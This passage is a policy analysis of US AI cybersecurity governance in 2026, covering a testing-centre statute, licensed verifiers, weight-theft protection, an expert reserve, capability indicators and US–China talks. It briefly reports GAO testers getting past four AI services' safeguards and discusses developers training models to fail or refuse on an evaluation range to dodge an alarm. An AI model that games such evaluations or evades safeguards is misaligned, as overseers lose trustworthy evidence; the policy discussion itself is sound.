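The White House was already working on its June order when IAPS published the playbook. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted to cut the 90-day window in the rejected May draft to 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days. Officials were therefore hearing from companies with a direct stake in the result, but this does not prove that lobbying led to the shorter window.

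Several organisations had made similar proposals. RAND recommended a larger pool of government AI expertise in November 2025, and participants at the Federation's meeting had discussed the same shortage four months earlier. The idea for the expert reserve could have come from any of these sources, from another IAPS report on emergency hiring, or from officials who had struggled to recruit.

Requests that name an exact figure or an unusual agency are easier to trace. The playbook's two clearest examples are the $84 million and the intelligence hub, and the government adopted neither. The playbook may still have had an effect by encouraging officials who already favoured its other proposals. A draft that changed after a briefing would be better evidence of influence, as would an official's account of where a clause came from. Think tanks could help by publishing the dates of their briefings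 and the text they proposed.

### Funding, careers and missing information

The Federation's report says that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded both the report and the meeting. The Institute also co-hosted the meeting, and one of its staff wrote one of the three background papers. The report's policy options include compulsory testing before release and greater liability, which fit the Institute's outlook. The authors say that their views do not necessarily match the funder's. But a funder can also influence a meeting through the guest list and the background reading, and the disclaimer does not show whether that happened.

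Google.org funded the CSIS report, which creates a potential conflict of interest because some of the report's proposals would increase demand for cloud and security services that Google sells. The IAPS playbook names its authors but no funder.

The Federation, IAPS, a Republican committee chairman and OpenAI all want more money for CAISI. Their agreement is a reason for more confidence in the proposal because they have opposing interests. OpenAI may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator, but that would not explain the others' support.

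People also move between governments, developers and think tanks. Withers, who wrote *Tipping the Scales* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was a policy analyst for several New Zealand government departments. Taylor, who set up the centre now called CAISSI, went on to run an AI company. Such people know how an agency works and which proposals it could carry out, but they may also avoid offending a former colleague or a future employer. The expert reserve would increase this movement, because its members would advise the government in a crisis and then return to their usual jobs. An agency could reduce conflicts of interest by publishing the names of members' employers and excluding members from decisions about those companies.

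Secrecy limits what outside critics can say. The NSA's tests are classified, the memorandum has a classified annex, and the government has refused to release its framework for reviewing models. A think tank can point out that a 30-day review is short, but it cannot check whether the NSA tested the right things. The Federation's proposal for outside assessors would solve this only for selected organisations that receive clearance, and most think tanks would not.

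Much think tank advice also leaves out who should act and what it would cost. The CNAS (2025) summary recommends that policymakers "double down on policies to shore up cybersecurity", which gives officials little they can act on. Rosen and Covino are better at naming agencies, but they name no lead agency for the reserve corps or the accreditation of auditors, and the $84 million is the only cost in the playbook. When the White House ordered work on an expert reserve, it had to choose a lead agency itself.

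### Official advisers that publish

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal work for Congress, gives public advice on programmes it does not run. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, draws on research, agency documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. It finds that AI has increased the reach of familiar attacks. In February, for example, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that did not require a second proof of identity.

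GAO lists 16 policy options under four goals: better security guidance and practice, more research, control of AI tools throughout their use, and a stronger workforce. The options include shared security requirements, more places to test AI and wider use of basic protections. GAO describes them as a menu and does not choose among them. It addresses them to legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and industry together, so it can be as unspecific as a think tank about who should act.

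GAO's list is more cautious about automation than the playbook, in which Rosen and Covino call for the government to expand automated defence quickly. GAO's options include requiring a person to approve consequential actions, keeping simpler tools ready in case the AI fails, and restricting autonomous systems in important roles until someone certifies them. Both concerns are reasonable. A defender that waits for approval may lose to a fast attacker, but an AI system that wrongly disconnects a hospital's records could harm patients even when there is no attack. An agency could let AI search for flaws and isolate ordinary laptops immediately, but require approval before it acts on systems that patients depend on.

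GAO can also investigate companies in ways that few think tanks could. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four popular AI services and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. All four developers responded in writing, and GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials to compare the services. The tests therefore show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. GAO's work also reaches legislators more directly than most think tank reports do. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress and plans an early hearing on AI risks.

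The main drawback of reports from GAO, the National Academies and the Congressional Research Service is the time they take. IAPS published its playbook within two months of the Mythos announcement, while GAO's cybersecurity report took more than seven. The National Academies spent 11 weeks on its consultation, and the Congressional Research Service explained Executive Order 14409 about five weeks after Trump signed it. Congress can start work on a bill from a think tank's proposal, then check the proposal's facts against these slower sources.

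### Useful work open to think tanks now

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the task force will review how organisations report AI incidents and what existing powers allow. If the period began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. A think tank could send the task force a short common reporting form, a list of the agencies that should receive it, and an explanation of what CISA should do. IAPS' draft standard for internal models already contains part of this.

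Obernolte's withdrawn amendment leaves an even clearer need for someone to estimate what CAISSI would cost, depending on which models it tests. One budget might cover tests of the few strongest American models each year, another might add foreign open-weight models, and a third might add models that companies use only internally. Former testers could estimate the staff and computing each would need, and publish their assumptions so that both parties could challenge them.

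The incoming Democratic majority in the House wants to reverse cuts to agencies and hire cybersecurity staff faster, a committee aide said in MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. The aide said recent disruptions, including a nationwide halt to flights, had put pressure on members to respond. The transportation secretary blamed the halt on a badly configured router. Restricting AI models would not have prevented the halt, so think tanks could help legislators distinguish such failures from attacks.

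Think tanks could also track whether agencies have completed the tasks the memorandum gave them. There are more than a dozen, most with a deadline, and a public list could show which agencies had published a result, which had confirmed finishing the work in secret and which had not replied. Several tasks have no deadline, including a State Department strategy for sharing intelligence findings about foreign AI with allies. Think tanks in Britain, Europe and Japan could ask their own cyber agencies which findings they need most and send Washington a joint list.

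## Measures that need new laws, budgets or treaties

Agencies can do much of the work described so far with their existing powers. The measures in this table take longer because they need a law, a budget, trained people or another government's agreement. The times are rough estimates based on deadlines in pending bills and the usual pace of hiring, construction and diplomacy.

| Measure | Who must act | What is missing | Likely time |
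|---|---|---|---|
| A statute for CAISSI | Congress and the president | A law and steady funding | One to two years |
| Accredited verifiers | Congress and the Commerce Department | Licensing rules and qualified firms | About two years |
| Data centres that resist theft by states | Developers, chip makers, NIST and the NSA | Tested designs and money | Three to five years |
| An expert reserve and crisis council | The White House and its personnel office | Cleared people and a written mandate | About a year |
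| Indicators tied to responses | Testing centres and cyber agencies | Agreed thresholds | Several months |
| Limits on AI-run cyber operations | The United States, China and others | Ways to check compliance | Many years, if ever |

### A statute for CAISSI

An executive-branch decision created CAISI, so a later administration could close it or change its job. In January Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that he supported establishing the centre in law but wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

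The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee approved in June, goes further. It would require the centre to evaluate American models and those of foreign adversaries, including for cyber risks, and to compare progress in the two. The centre's director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The bill would also let the centre pay up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal limits, with pay capped at the vice president's salary.

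Developers would still decide whether to give the centre their models, and the director could choose not to publish a result. The centre could not release a developer's information without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the related activity. This protection might make companies more candid. But if a developer showed the centre a dangerous fault, a regulator would need evidence from another source before acting.

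The amount is also unsettled. An earlier draft from June proposed $100 million a year instead of $20 million, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, told colleagues he supported more than $20 million.

If the president signed the same text on 1 July 2027, the centre would need a director by 1 October and a definition of the models it covers by late December. New money would probably not arrive before October, when the fiscal year starts. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so a range that CAISSI began building in October might not be ready until spring 2028. These delays are a good reason for Congress to settle the budget early in the new session.

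### Accredited verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of check on AI developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier, an outside organisation that checks developers' safety claims, to judge whether the plan is good enough. The second check matters more, because a company can follow a poor plan perfectly.

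Verifying that protection is good enough is also much harder. The bill defines "good enough" as protection that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test measures whether protection does this, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would be tempted to hire the more lenient one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes some protection against this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

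Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and campaigns for this approach, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a fixed test. But verifiers might also compete by being lenient. Commerce may not discover a verifier's bad work until something goes wrong, so it would be safer for the department to assign verifiers than to let developers pick them.

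In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He thinks evaluators working inside the company would partly solve this problem. The bill would come close to that arrangement by letting verifiers see unredacted records at any time.

Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules, and firms would then have to apply and hire staff. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged in July that neither the government nor outside testers were ready to evaluate models at scale. CAISSI could publish draft criteria for competence and independence now. The six companies that signed the September accord have to find auditors anyway, and their experience would show which criteria work before Congress makes any mandatory.

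### Data centres that can protect model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. If a hostile state stole an unreleased model, defenders would immediately lose their head start against that state, even if open-weight models were still far behind. Rosen and Covino write that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

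A strong firewall is not enough against a state, which can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or send someone into the building. Rosen and Covino want the government to speed up standards for high-security data centres and pay for research on two technologies. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so an administrator cannot simply read the model's weights. Tamper-resistant hardware blocks or reveals physical interference, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case.

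A data centre can also limit how fast information leaves it. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only outgoing line carries one megabyte a second, a thief would need the whole line for about 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. The same line could carry about 250 short text answers a second. That is plenty for a model that only the company's researchers use, but far too little for a popular public service, so this protection suits unreleased models best.

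Such measures cost money and slow research, and Rosen and Covino would start with a small pilot to find out how much. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A rival that skipped this work would gain those six weeks, which is a good argument for a common standard.

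The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights and to report any unauthorised access to them. California requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. The bill leaves the Commerce Department to set the level of protection, so somebody would still have to write the technical standard.

Open-weight models tend to catch up within months, so protecting any one model helps only briefly. But a secure building would protect every model the developer trains there for a decade or more. Including secure rooms and processors in the design costs much less than adding them later, so the pilot should come before companies build their next sites.

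### A reserve of experts and a crisis council

Security clearances can take months, so agencies need to vet specialists before an attack. The expert reserve in President Trump's June memorandum would let officials do this. Rosen and Covino propose calling up the members of such a reserve as special government employees, a category of temporary staff who normally work no more than 130 days a year.

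The proposed crisis council, which the memorandum left out, would need a clear rule for when to meet. It might meet, for example, when an AI agent has disrupted hospitals in two states, or when an operator cannot stop its own agent. Specialists from the reserve could read the agent's logs to work out whether closing one account would end the attack or copies were running elsewhere.

The White House could set up the council by order, without waiting for Congress. The council would only need to advise, because other officials have the power to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full finding. The council could supply the technical evidence for either decision.

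Most of the experts would come from developers, so officials would have to keep them off cases involving their employer or its direct rivals. That could leave very few people for an incident at a leading company. The reserve should therefore also include academics, retired government testers and staff of national laboratories.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins give a strong reason to start early. They argue that if civilian agencies cannot handle an AI crisis, presidents will turn to the military and the intelligence agencies, which tend toward secrecy and central control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI failures through its contacts in industry and government. Those contacts are useful, but they don't give the caucus a right to see a developer's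 logs.

### Indicators tied to responses

Officials respond faster to a new danger if they have already agreed which warning signs to watch for and how to respond to each. Rosen and Covino want the intelligence director's office to draw up a list of these signs and responses with CAISSI and the National Cyber Director. The responses might include stronger export controls or more money for automated defence.

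Bad indicators are easy to choose. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training.

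Going by the figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, where lower is better, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of ability, against 137 for GPT-4.5. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that companies also divide text into different units, which makes their scores hard to compare.

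For cyber policy it makes more sense to watch what a model can do on a range. An agreement between British and American agencies might look like this, with all the numbers chosen for illustration:

- **Sign:** an open-weight model takes administrator control of the research zone in Zero Energy.
- **Threshold:** it succeeds in at least 3 of 10 runs, at no more than $500 a run, in separate tests by AISI and CAISSI.
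- **Response:** CISA and the NCSC warn essential services within a day. Within a week, operators disconnect systems that don't need outside access and isolate those they cannot patch. Developers offer closed models of similar strength to more defenders.
- **End date:** the measures lapse after 90 days unless the agencies publish a reason to renew them.

The agencies may not have long to prepare. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one could pass this threshold in spring 2027.

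A model can pass or fail by luck, and the rule determines how often. The table shows how likely each rule is to trigger the response for a weak model, which succeeds in 10% of runs, and for a strong model, which succeeds in 50%.

| Rule | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 runs | 65% | 99.9% |
| At least 3 successes in 10 runs | 7% | 95% |
| At least 3 successes in 10 runs, in each of two tests | 0.5% | 89% |

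Requiring both testers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms about the weak model, but it means missing the strong one about one time in nine. The agencies could miss it less often by running more attempts whenever the two results disagree. The calculation assumes the range works properly. A mistake in its settings, like the one that made Zero Energy easier, could cause a false alarm in both tests.

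A false alarm would waste staff time and make operators less likely to believe the next warning. The response in the example would still be useful, because operators ought to isolate unpatched systems anyway. A mistaken export ban or order to suspend a model would do more harm, so those measures should require stronger evidence than a range result.

Developers may also try to influence the result. To avoid the alarm, a developer could train its model to refuse or fail on anything resembling the range, or, to gain publicity, it could train the model to pass. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining could lead developers to rely more on later training, which can teach models to optimize for scores. Testers can keep several secret versions of the range and retrain open models to remove refusals. Governments can also game an indicator by delaying a test whose result would be inconvenient.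 A fixed deadline, such as 14 days after a model's weights become available, would make that harder.

### Agreements with China and other states

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

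The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. If an American company's test agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and how to block the agent. Both governments need to name offices that answer day and night, agree on what a first message contains and hold regular drills. Each government can check that the other answers, but it cannot be sure that a reported accident was really accidental, since the other could use the same excuse for an attack it had ordered.

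Limits on AI-run cyber operations would be much harder to verify. A promise not to attack power grids is partly checkable because a victim can often detect an attack, though it may not know which state was responsible or whether a criminal group acted alone. A promise that a person will approve every attack is almost impossible to check from outside, because the network traffic looks the same either way. Checking would require the attacker's own records, which no intelligence agency is likely to open to a rival.

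Counting the systems would not work either, because a state can run Kimi K3 on 64 processors and could easily hide them in an ordinary data centre. Very large training runs are easier to detect because they need so many chips and so much power, but a limit on training would not control how a state used the models it already had.

Governments can at least set rules for their own operations. In the summer of 2026, a presidential memorandum created a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. The article proposes that officials test each system on a cyber range and certify it before use, that operators be able to shut it down, and that tamper-proof logs record what it does. Congress would be told about any operation that exceeded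 its limits. These rules would help the United States check, before using the channel, whether its own agent had caused an incident, although they would not directly reassure China.

A binding treaty is unlikely for years because it would need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate and a way to check compliance. Technical work on verification could start much sooner. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill to let AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety measures, testing and verification. By contrast, the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise CAISSI to cooperate with testing centres abroad, but not with those of foreign adversaries. Congress could make a narrow exception for verification methods and incident reports without allowing the centre to share anything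 about American models.

### Where Congress stands

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. In September, Obernolte said that 11 AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee. None had reached the House floor. He hoped to combine them with the FRONTIER Act, which was before another committee, for a vote in December. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was instead rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Limits on chip sales to China have a better chance of passing because lawmakers are trying to attach them to the annual defence bill.

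Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump can veto anything that passes, so supporters of new rules will still need Republican votes. They also have to settle which committees are in charge of AI. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a single panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

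Several groups have already told the next Congress what they want:

- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes compulsory risk assessments and tests, with power to block unsafe models. He also wants evaluators inside companies, limits tied to progress on safety, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.
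- Trahan's revised bill would add incident reports and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models.
- Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.
- At a conference on 1 December, policy experts urged developers and infrastructure operators to work together more closely, according to Keith (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*.

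Incident reporting is the most likely of these measures to win votes from both parties. It was in the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced together, and it does not require Congress to decide who may stop a release.

### The risk of writing the wrong rules

Opponents of early legislation argue that Congress will write today's assumptions into law and be slow to correct them. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is already an example. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, were trained with less computation than that. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, recommends a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

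The FRONTIER Act's reviews would not help with the problem McCandlish describes, although review dates are the usual response to it. Officials would review the threshold at least every two years, but they could only raise it. Congress could fix this by letting officials lower the threshold too, with the 180 days' notice that the bill already requires for any change.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would expire after five years, which would force Congress to reconsider it. But the expiry date could also close a useful testing centre because of an unrelated dispute, much as the 2015 information-sharing law lapsed in 2025. A better rule would require a public review every two years and leave the law in force until Congress changed it.

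Narrow duties also reduce the risk that a law will become outdated. A duty to report an AI agent's break-in at another company would still make sense in 2030, however developers train their models by then, while a rule based on a fixed amount of computation or a pass mark on Zero Energy probably would not.

Delay can also produce bad rules. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that officials without prepared options may respond to the next surprise with a crackdown, as the Commerce Department did in June.
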